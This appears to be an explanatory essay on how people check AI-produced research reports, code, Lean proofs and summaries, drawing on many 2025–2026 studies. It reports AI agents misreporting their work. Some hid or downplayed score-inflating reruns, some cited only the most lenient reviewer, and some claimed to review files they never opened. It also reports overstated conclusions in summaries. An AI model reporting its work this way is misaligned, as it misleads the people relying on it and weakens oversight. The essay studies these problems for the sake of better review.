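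The models' own write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts, which record their reasoning and actions. Epoch AI's researchers read the transcripts and discovered that when the models struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so repeating a run often enough and keeping the best score will look like an improvement. Both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

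The researchers left the gains from the reruns out of their own assessment. They also compared scores after similar amounts of training time, because Sol's method was much slower. Without the time adjustment, a generous assessment would have put Sol at 35% of the human improvement.

Both models' write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reviewer who compared each sentence with the results might have found nothing to correct.

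GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher, but its training data probably included the human technique. It based its method on a partial version of that technique without attribution. The researchers could tell partly because the model had searched the provided code for the technique's abbreviation.

The problem extends beyond these models. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that none of the 135 AI-generated papers in one assessment met all the criteria scientists had set.

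An agent's work can be poor even when the agent reports it honestly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

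The research team read the agents' work records and all their saved code. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. Assistant agents had invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

The original authors objected to the agents' choices and reasoning. For the question about tables, the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa thought the results on personas clearly came from choices the agent had made after the fact. Both agents had relied on artificial or hand-picked data. All of this was in the papers, but Nguyen and Africa had spent months on the same questions and knew what a convincing test would need. A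 reader without that background might well have taken a long list of failed experiments as strong evidence.

It was also clear from the logs how little the agents had explored, which readers could not have seen from the papers. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. The agents had also sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient recommended accepting early versions. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports as important context, although the other tools had been much more critical.

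Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the AI reviewer that the agents used on their own drafts never recommended acceptance either, and it raised many of the same criticisms.

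The team repeated the study on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no working method and reported this result. The same model left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch AI. The difference may come from the task, since Epoch AI had asked for a method that beat a certain score, while a research question can have a negative answer. An honest report on one task is weak evidence that the model's next report will be honest.

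AI systems can do some of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors AI checkers detect in studies of public policy. The first reasoning models found around 30%, and in July 2026 one model reached 99% on papers with a single error. AI checkers are therefore worth using, especially when a manager has little time to review a long report. But a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that an agent has looked at everything it was asked to check. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files, and in about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user.

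A checker that sees only the finished report also can't find calculations that the report leaves out. Suppose the consultancy's AI system worked out the savings from a new depot in twelve ways and reported the largest figure. The manager could open the right invoices, run the code again and get the same answer, but she would need the log to find out about the other eleven calculations.

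## Reviewing AI-written code, specifications and proofs

A software reviewer can run the work to see whether it does its job, which isn't possible with a report. That ability matters more as AI systems write more of the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. LeMagIT's article on the filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), reports that Claude writes 90% of its own code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic sells coding tools and has early access to its own models, so the share is probably lower at most other companies.

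### What a reviewer of code can inspect

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which other people can review before anyone merges it into the program. Suppose the city with the bus depot has its own maintenance software, and an AI agent opens a pull request meant to sort the list of buses waiting for a brake inspection so that the bus that has gone longest without one comes first. The reviewer has five things to look at.

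The description is the agent's own summary of the change and, as Yang and colleagues found, may contain claims that the agent's records don't support. The reviewer needs it anyway, because the code alone cannot show what the city wanted.

Review websites display the changed lines, which are those the agent added or removed, with a few unchanged lines around them. From these the reviewer can see that the program now sorts buses by last inspection date, but not that the second garage writes its dates in a different format, because the code that reads those dates is in a file the agent did not change.

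To find that problem she has to open the surrounding code. Farrag (2026) measured how often reviewers refer to it in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited some documentation, and a reviewer pointed out that a different function, defined in a file outside the change, was the more common choice. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's program misses many such references, and reviewers can also read other files without mentioning them. The odds of such a comment rose by about a third with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for pull requests by people.

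Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are reassuring only if the expected results are right and the inputs include the difficult cases. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If its code mistakenly lists the most recently inspected bus first, its tests may check for that same order and pass.

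Finally, the reviewer can run the changed program on her own computer. If she loads the real list of buses, she might notice that every bus from the second garage is at the bottom. Running the program also exposed the failed database fix that Yang and colleagues described.

Few people do all of this for every change. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people about programming with AI, in which 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers have probably missed subtle bugs in colleagues' code too, so this result is less useful than the finding that people who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more of these bugs. Respondents with more years of experience said they read the code more carefully.

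For a direct comparison with human work, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these respondents, 61.1% said that they require more evidence before approving AI work, 27.6% require about the same, and 11.3% require less. Their other answers give some idea of what "more evidence" means:

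| What respondents said they do | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic themselves to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
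| Block the change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents use tests more when reviewing AI work, but are less willing to approve it on the basis of those tests. A test can help a reviewer find a fault, but she may not trust it to rule faults out, especially if the AI wrote it. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

Survey respondents chose about three kinds of check for complicated logic in both human and AI work, but they divided their review time differently. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, understanding the description came first on average for human work and fourth for AI work. Running the code locally ranked higher for AI work than for human work.

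Many respondents also explained why AI work was harder to approve. The most common reason, given in 40.5% of those answers, was that the change might not fit the rest of the project, which a reviewer can't judge from the changed lines. Others missed having an author who could explain why the code was written that way. The share who would stop reviewing because it was unclear who was responsible for the code doubled from 14.6% to 29.3%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper from the same survey, therefore separates correctness from what it calls reviewability. A correct change can still be hard to review if it comes without a rationale, test evidence, or a person who will maintain it.

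### What the records of pull requests show

GitHub, the website where many programmers share code, publicly records who commented on a pull request and when, so researchers can study reviews without relying on what people say in surveys. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used these records to study 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI systems, and 16% had any visible human involvement.

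The researchers also compared agents and people within the same projects, and found that at least one person had taken part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. In these projects, 29% of the agents' 9,616 pull requests had no recorded review, against 35% of the 5,574 by people. The overall share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review is high because of the remaining projects, where it was about 74%. Some of these may be projects where a single developer directs an agent and merges what it produces.

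The clearest difference within the shared projects was whether people reviewed alone or alongside AI systems. Among pull requests that had a review, people alone had reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones, while people and AI systems had both reviewed 34% and 22%, respectively. (The 30% and 31% above are shares of all pull requests, including those without a review.) So people were about as likely to take part when an agent had written the code as when a person had, but they were more likely to do so alongside an AI reviewer.

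On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI system, for example to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. A reviewer may ask an agent to fix something after reading the code carefully, but may also be passing on an error message without having read any code.

These records can both overstate and understate human review. Duma and colleagues count a comment such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as review, so the 30% may include changes that someone barely looked at. But a developer can read every line, run the program and merge the change without leaving a comment, and the researchers had to count that as no review. The figures also combine merged changes with rejected and ignored ones, though an unreviewed change does no harm if nobody merges it.

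Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for pull requests by people, which held steady at about 14%.

It is harder to tell whether this review was independent. In the same study, the developer who had asked the agent for the change was the only person to examine it in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human work was 21.5%. Agents' work has a higher rate of independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, but a lower rate if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible. Someone who typed a two-sentence request has not seen the code before, so reading it is more of a check than rereading one's own work. But the same person is unlikely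 to notice if the request itself was mistaken.

Even when people do review, they may look less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents, with 11,429 reviews in total. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early period to 36.8% in the late one, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were simply comments. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

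Yu and colleagues think the best explanation for these results is habituation, meaning that reviewers grew used to acceptable code and inspected it less. They note that agents' pull requests stayed about the same size and that approval of human work in the same projects fell. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved, since all of them received updates during 2025. The researchers acknowledge this but had no measure of code quality. They treat the drop in comments as evidence against improvement, but better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of longer queues rather than longer reading.

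Agarwal and colleagues describe their result as the opposite of Yu and colleagues', because they found oversight growing rather than weakening. I think the two results conflict less than that suggests.

Yu and colleagues measured how closely regular reviewers examined agents' changes in the months up to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues studied the period from about then onwards, and measured whether anyone reviewed the changes at all. A project can review more of its agents' changes while spending less effort on each.

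### Why stated and recorded behaviour differ

People appear in the review records of AI work less often than one might expect, given that 61% of reviewers demand more evidence for it. This is partly because GitHub doesn't record most of what the survey respondents described, such as reasoning through the critical cases or running the program on their own computers. A reviewer who spends an hour on these checks and then writes "lgtm" looks the same in the data as one who read only the title.

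The survey also probably exaggerates the difference. Respondents answered each question about human work first and then saw the AI version on the same page, which encourages them to contrast the two. They may also have wanted to appear careful, as with the chatbot users who reported more checking than their recorded behaviour suggests. And the survey asked what people do when they review a change, while the records also include changes that nobody reviewed.

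A third possibility is that reviewers sincerely distrust AI code in general but don't act on that distrust when reviewing a particular piece of code. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect.

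Labels may still matter. Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller experiments with students that found some effect. In one, students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labeled as machine-made. In the other, students who knew that code came from an AI put more effort into some kinds of checking. Experiments with labels also leave out much of what reviewers say they care about, such as whether they know the person who prompted the AI and whether that person can answer questions.

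The effect of complexity is more worrying than the label's lack of effect, because participants let more errors through in complicated code, where reviewers most need to be strict. Requiring agents to submit small, simple changes may therefore achieve more than requiring reviewers to take extra care with AI work. The survey respondents seem to have some sense of this, since 57.7% said that the size of a change affects their initial trust in AI work, compared with 45.0% for human work.

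### How machine checking moves the work to the specification

Reviewers can avoid some of this difficulty by having a machine check complicated code against a specification, a statement of what the program must do. Somebody still has to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior.

The function that sorts the buses receives the number of days since each bus's last inspection, say [40, 95, 40], and should return the same numbers with the largest first. Suppose the specification requires only that no number in the output comes before a larger one. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers to put in the wrong order. It would pass the machine's check for every possible input, but it would never give the city any buses to inspect.

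The obvious repairs don't quite work:

| Specification | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, as long as the input, and using only numbers from the input | [95, 95, 95] |
| In order, as long as the input, and using every number from the input and no others | [95, 95, 40] |
| In order, and each number appears as often as in the input | None |

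The missing condition is the one in the last row. It requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, which mathematicians call a permutation. Written out in full, the specification has two parts:

- for any two neighbouring numbers in the output, the first is at least as large as the second;
- for every number x, the output contains x exactly as many times as the input does.

Only [95, 40, 40] satisfies both. For a list of numbers, these two conditions leave no room for a wrong answer.

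The specification doesn't cover ties. Two of the buses have gone 40 days without an inspection, and the city may not care which comes first, or it may want the older bus at the top. The specification also doesn't cover how long the sorting takes or whether the numbers were right to begin with. If the program misreads the second garage's dates, it will sort the wrong numbers and still meet the specification.

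Tests have the same weakness. A programmer could try the function on a thousand random lists, check only that each output is in order, and never discover that the function always returns an empty list. Tests also cover only the inputs that somebody chose, while a mathematical proof can cover every input, but neither tests nor proofs check a condition that nobody wrote down.

A missing condition is hard to spot by reading because the conditions on the page are all true. The city, for example, does want the output to be in order. Reviewers can look for the simplest program that would satisfy the specification, as in the table, and ask whether anyone would be happy with it.

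There seems to be little direct research on how people review specifications or requirements written by an AI system. The closest evidence is that the data analysts Gu and colleagues observed often didn't notice when the AI had answered a slightly different question. An AI-written specification can also describe a slightly different task from the one intended. If the same system then writes the code and the proof, they will match the specification but not what the city wanted.

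### What to read when Lean accepts a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step. A Lean statement of the full specification for the bus function could look like this:

```
theorem busSort_correct (days : List Nat) :
    (busSort days).Pairwise (· ≥ ·) ∧ (busSort days).Perm days
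```

The first line introduces `days`, any list of whole numbers from zero upwards. The second line states that the output of `busSort` is sorted from largest to smallest and (`∧`) that it is a permutation of `days`. The proof would follow and might run to hundreds of lines. If Lean accepts it, the reviewer can know the statement is true without reading the proof, but she still needs to read three other things.

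One is the theorem statement. If it stopped before the `∧`, Lean would accept a proof for the function that always returns an empty list.

She also has to read the definitions of the terms in the theorem's statement. `Pairwise` and `Perm` come with Lean, and many people have used them. But if the AI had defined its own term, such as `InOrder`, she would have to check that it means what its name suggests. If `InOrder` were true of every list, the theorem would be worthless. She should also check that `busSort` is the function the maintenance software actually runs, not a simplified copy.

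Finally, the reviewer reads the assumptions. Adding `(h : days.Nodup)` to the first line would limit the theorem to lists without repeated numbers, so it would no longer cover [40, 95, 40]. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a theorem assumes that a list is empty and also has three entries, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such list exists. A proof can also rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or contain the word `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing step. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so this part of the check is quick.

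The same three things matter in research mathematics, where the definitions can be much harder to read. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the published manuscript, and the achievement claimed in the announcement. Lean establishes the proposition, but a person has to compare it with the manuscript's theorem and then judge from the earlier literature whether the announcement's claim is fair. In one case the paper examines, reviewers were confident that the proof was right but wanted a clearer account of which methods were new.

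### The human audit of OpenAI's proofs

That audit concerns ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. An internal model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs. The main Lean proofs for all ten results contain no `sorry`, so the results as stated in Lean are proved. (Some accompanying files use the word on purpose, so a reviewer who only searched for it could raise a false alarm.) People still had to check that the Lean statements matched the manuscripts and that a mathematician could follow the written arguments.

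Sienicki and Sienicki collected 18 assessments of individual chapters, each of which covers one of the ten announced results. None of the assessments contains a confirmed error in a main result that has survived scrutiny. The audit is most useful for the way it describes the checking behind that conclusion. It has three labels for how a reviewer produced an assessment:

- **H**: a person wrote it and disclosed no significant use of generative AI.
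- **HA**: a person wrote it and disclosed significant help from AI.
- **AH**: an AI system produced or led the analysis, and a person independently checked it and took responsibility for it.

If the records support none of these, the audit leaves the assessment unclassified. It does not count a reviewer who disclosed nothing as having used no AI.

The labels describe who did the work but not how much of the proof they covered, so the audit also separates four findings. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid step, a broken condition or a counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader could fill in without changing the result. "Verification incomplete" means the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way.

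That last category matters because a reviewer who finds no errors may have checked everything or very little. One reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but stated that they had not rederived all the estimates behind it. Similarly, having 18 assessments does not mean there were 18 reviewers or 18 complete checks. Three of the ten chapters had only one assessment.

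Neither reviewer of the eighth chapter confirmed an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones. The stricter reviewer found several steps too compressed to check. The audit records this as incomplete verification and doesn't average the two opinions. Since Lean had accepted a proof of the main result, the doubt is mostly about whether people can follow the written argument and whether it matches the formal one.

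The human reviewers made mistakes too. In an early assessment of the sixth chapter, on quantum computing, they reported what looked like a serious error in a formula. The formula in the manuscript had a bar over one symbol, so it gave the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned it into the probability of success. The altered formula was open to a counterexample, so the objection was reasonable, but the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. Mathematicians have the same good reason as auditors to check the original document rather than a converted copy before they report an error.

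Later research can support a proof's conclusions, but only those it also establishes. OpenAI's fourth result includes an infinite family of examples that contradict a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. Another researcher, working independently of OpenAI but with help from one of its models, found a pair of such examples. One pair is enough to disprove the conjecture, so there is now separate support for the conclusion that it is false, but not for the existence of an infinite family. For the seventh result, on the difficulty of certain computing problems, a later paper proved a stronger theorem, which implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

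Sienicki and Sienicki are not independent of the material they judge, because they organised the review project and contributed to it, including the assessment of the sixth chapter. AI also helped write and check their article. They disclose all this and have published the underlying assessments, which readers can consult.

Some researchers now give similar details about their own papers. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had an AI agent write the analysis scripts, compute every statistic and draft the text of *More Effort or a Different Model?*, a study of AI code reviewers. They disclose that each of them checked 30 of the 90 code changes in the study. For another part, in which AI models classified the content of reviews, they state that "no person checked these codes". They still take full responsibility for the paper, but readers can see which results rest on AI judgement alone. A full review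 record would also need to identify the versions and sources that each person checked.

Hundreds of proofs are difficult for people to assess in detail. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). At the August rate of 18 assessments for ten results, 722 manuscripts would need about 1,300 assessments.

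About 45% of the October papers came with proof code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Reviewers can concentrate on the statements, definitions and assumptions in those 325 or so papers, but somebody has to follow the argument itself in the other 400, because a single wrong sign can invalidate it. Lean rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign. But if the wrong sign is in the theorem statement and the altered statement is still true, Lean will accept the proof, and only a reader who knows the intended theorem will notice.

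## What a reviewer misses by reading a summary

Reviewers of code and proofs usually have the work itself in front of them, but the director who decides about the bus depot has only an executive summary. A director who hasn't opened the report can't compare the summary with it, so which errors the director can notice depends on how the summary's writer, human or AI, changed the text.

### Four kinds of loss

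Suppose the summary of the depot report changes four statements, all of them correct in the report:

| Loss | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The new site is at risk of flooding | Nothing about flooding |
| Lost qualification | Repair costs could fall by 20% if the city also retires its oldest buses | Repair costs will fall by 20% |
| Overgeneralisation | Mechanics at two of the five garages lost time because of cramped workshops | Mechanics lose time because of cramped workshops |
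| Added error | Repair costs rose in 2024 | Repair costs rose in 2024 because the depot is old |

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice in a summary because nothing on the page is wrong. A director might ask about flooding, but only from experience of buying land. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI tools that write clinical notes, concluded that doctors can find omissions harder to catch than false statements because they have to recognise what is absent. A summary of a board paper can likewise leave out a warning in the appendix without the directors noticing.

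When a summary drops a qualification, the sentence that remains still reads normally. A sceptical reader may doubt that costs will fall by 20%, but can't tell which condition is missing. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined phone calls in which doctors discussed heart attack patients before moving them to another hospital. Several times, the referring doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, but the AI summary recorded it as given. A receiving doctor who relied on that summary could skip a dose the patient still needed.

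Adding a qualification can be just as dangerous. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested software on a simulated case of pneumonia with sepsis. The doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start a specific antibiotic. In the AI-written note, admission was only to be considered, and antibiotics were to be started only if tests confirmed an infection. This was the only error in the study that the researchers rated as carrying a risk of death, and it reads like ordinary medical caution.

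Overgeneralisations are a little easier to suspect. A careful reader who sees "Mechanics lose time" should ask which mechanics, and how many. But the answer is in the report, not the summary, and many true statements are worded just as generally.

Readers are most likely to catch an error that the summary adds, because it may contradict something they know or another line of the summary. But many added errors are plausible. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* includes a case in which an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". In a case from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the summary stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. The doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the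 lower dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. The increase was real, so only someone who opened the record or remembered the patient could have known that the reason was invented.

### The chance that a wrong statement is visible

A summary also hides errors that were already in the report. Assume that the depot report's three wrong statements fall at random among its 40, and that the summary repeats six of the 40 exactly. The first wrong statement then has a 34 in 40 chance of being outside the summary. If it is, the second has a 33 in 39 chance, and then the third has a 32 in 38 chance. The chance that the summary contains none of them is:

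(34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 35,904 / 59,280 ≈ 61%

In those cases, a reviewer could check all six statements in the summary against their sources and find them correct. She would probably then be more confident in the other 34, which include all three errors.

In the remaining 39% of cases, the summary includes at least one wrong statement, but a reader who doesn't open the source still has to notice it. If she has an even chance of noticing each wrong statement she sees, her overall chance of noticing any falls from 39% to about 21%. It would be lower still for errors like the two swapped digits in the repair bill.

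Wrong statements are more likely to appear in a summary than in a random sample of the report, because writers choose statements that matter to the conclusion, and a claim that has lost its conditions sounds more important than an accurate one. Suppose the summary takes its six statements from the ten boldest in the report, and those ten include two of the report's three wrong statements. The chance that neither appears in the summary is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 13%, so the director will very likely see at least one.

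Mistakes about definitions, excluded data or methods are more likely to stay hidden, because they are usually in the body of a report and a summary may have no room for them. Errors also come in groups. If all three wrong statements rest on the same misread spreadsheet, the summary may include all of them or none. If each statement still has a 6 in 40 chance of being included, the chance of seeing none then rises to 85%.

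Studies of medical notes suggest that both effects are real. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that serious fabrications were most common in the section on the plan for the patient, which a colleague is likely to read first. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that the most frequent omissions were patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had described. A normal finding can rule out a diagnosis, though all of these details are easy to treat as background.

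The 61% is therefore probably too high for an error behind the main recommendation and too low for one in a definition or an assumption. The calculation also covers only wrong statements. Leaving the flood risk out of the summary would mislead the director even if all 40 statements in the report were right.

### How AI summaries change research findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes that broaden a finding: dropping the number or group it applied to, moving it from the past to the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

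Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state a broader conclusion. The researchers gave the newer models 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already stated one. Between 76 and 93 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's 100 summaries did, depending on the instructions. Across the three worst models (LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek), the increase ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in this respect.

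For 100 full articles, the researchers also had summaries medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the expert ones. Because a ratio of odds is larger than a ratio of percentages here, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common in the AI summaries. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, so it's possible to shorten a paper without broadening its conclusions.

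Some of the changes are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and a summary changed this to "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would take these to mean much the same thing. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the summaries' conclusions were broader than the original's, not whether the broader conclusions were justified.

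Other changes could affect treatment. One trial found that two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. It omitted the doses and the time limit, and added a general claim about safety that the quoted conclusion had not made.

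Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with 24 broad conclusions in 100 summaries when told to avoid inaccuracies and 31 when simply asked for a summary. A manager therefore can't rely on adding "be accurate" to the prompt as a safeguard.

Those models are now old, but the problem remains. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting passages from the documents the report cited, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An AI judge then rated how far the conclusion went beyond this evidence, from 1 to 5. The researchers treat a score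 of 3 or more as materially misleading.

Depending on the set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol reached that score on 25% to 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 on 45% to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research on 85% to 93%. In one example, a report concluded that a certain way of generating images looked more promising than an established one. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the newer method's images, but its results also showed the method scoring lower on a standard test.

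The rates may be somewhat high, since the second agent's job was to find anything that counted against a conclusion. The task was also harder than summarising one abstract, so the results don't show that Claude models have become worse since 2025. Choosing a model based on an older test is still risky. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for science summaries, but in the newer study two GPT models overstated their evidence least.

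One of those two, GPT-5.6 Luna, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. A system that hasn't opened a paper may have seen only its abstract, which is a summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section.

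Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine learning abstracts after AI writing tools arrived, while assertive words stayed about as common. Other changes in the field could explain part of the drop. But if AI tools are a cause, a finding can lose some of its hedging when a researcher uses AI to write the abstract, and more when someone else uses AI to summarise it.

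### What doctors catch in AI-written notes

Medicine is the best-studied case of people approving AI summaries. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and the doctor edits and signs it and remains responsible for what it says. Doctors have a large advantage over the depot director because they heard the consultation themselves. If they miss something, a reader who never saw the source will probably miss it too.

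Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, sentence by sentence. The doctors labelled 1.47% of the sentences in the notes as invented, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as relevant but left out. They considered 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. O'Kane and colleagues repeat all four percentages, which make inventions look like the greater danger.

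The 450 notes contained 84 major inventions and 286 major omissions, so major omissions were more than three times as common. The percentages can't be compared directly because they are shares of very different totals, with almost four times as many sentences in the transcripts as in the notes.

The researchers work for a company that makes this kind of software and were testing ways to improve it. The rate of invented content they found is also at the bottom of the range in the literature, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives as 1.47% to 61.6%.

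Anderson and colleagues tested five AI scribes on 14 simulated consultations and also found that most errors (76.3%) were omissions. On average, 26.3% of the key facts were missing or wrong. A free product raised the average with 46.1%, but the four commercial ones still ranged from 16.7% to 23.3%. Two of the five products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

These studies measured the drafts, but Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, also looked at what doctors did with them. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds. Independent doctors who didn't know how each note was produced rated the edited drafts slightly better than the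 notes written without AI.

An audit of the 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. This is encouraging, but it is only one error, and the physicians had written up the same case shortly before. A doctor at the end of a shift, or a director reading an executive summary, has less to check the text against.

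The audit also found six omissions. Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians had included the missing items in their handwritten notes, and 21 of 36 notes left them out. The researchers take this to mean that the items were not very important. That may be right, but busy people also leave out important things, and the other 15 notes did include the items. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone noticed that the items were missing from the draft and put them back.

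*Ambient scribe in general practice* found that AI-assisted notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer details of symptoms, even though doctors added material by hand. The software often failed to summarise the physical examination because the doctor hadn't described it aloud in enough detail. A transcript would not have helped a reviewer recover the examination findings, because they were never in it.

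Doctors also approve AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed drafts into which the researchers had planted errors. Anderson and colleagues, who cite the experiment, report that the doctors often missed clinically important errors. Anderson and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which 7.1% of the AI's replies to invented messages from cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm and 0.6% a risk of death.

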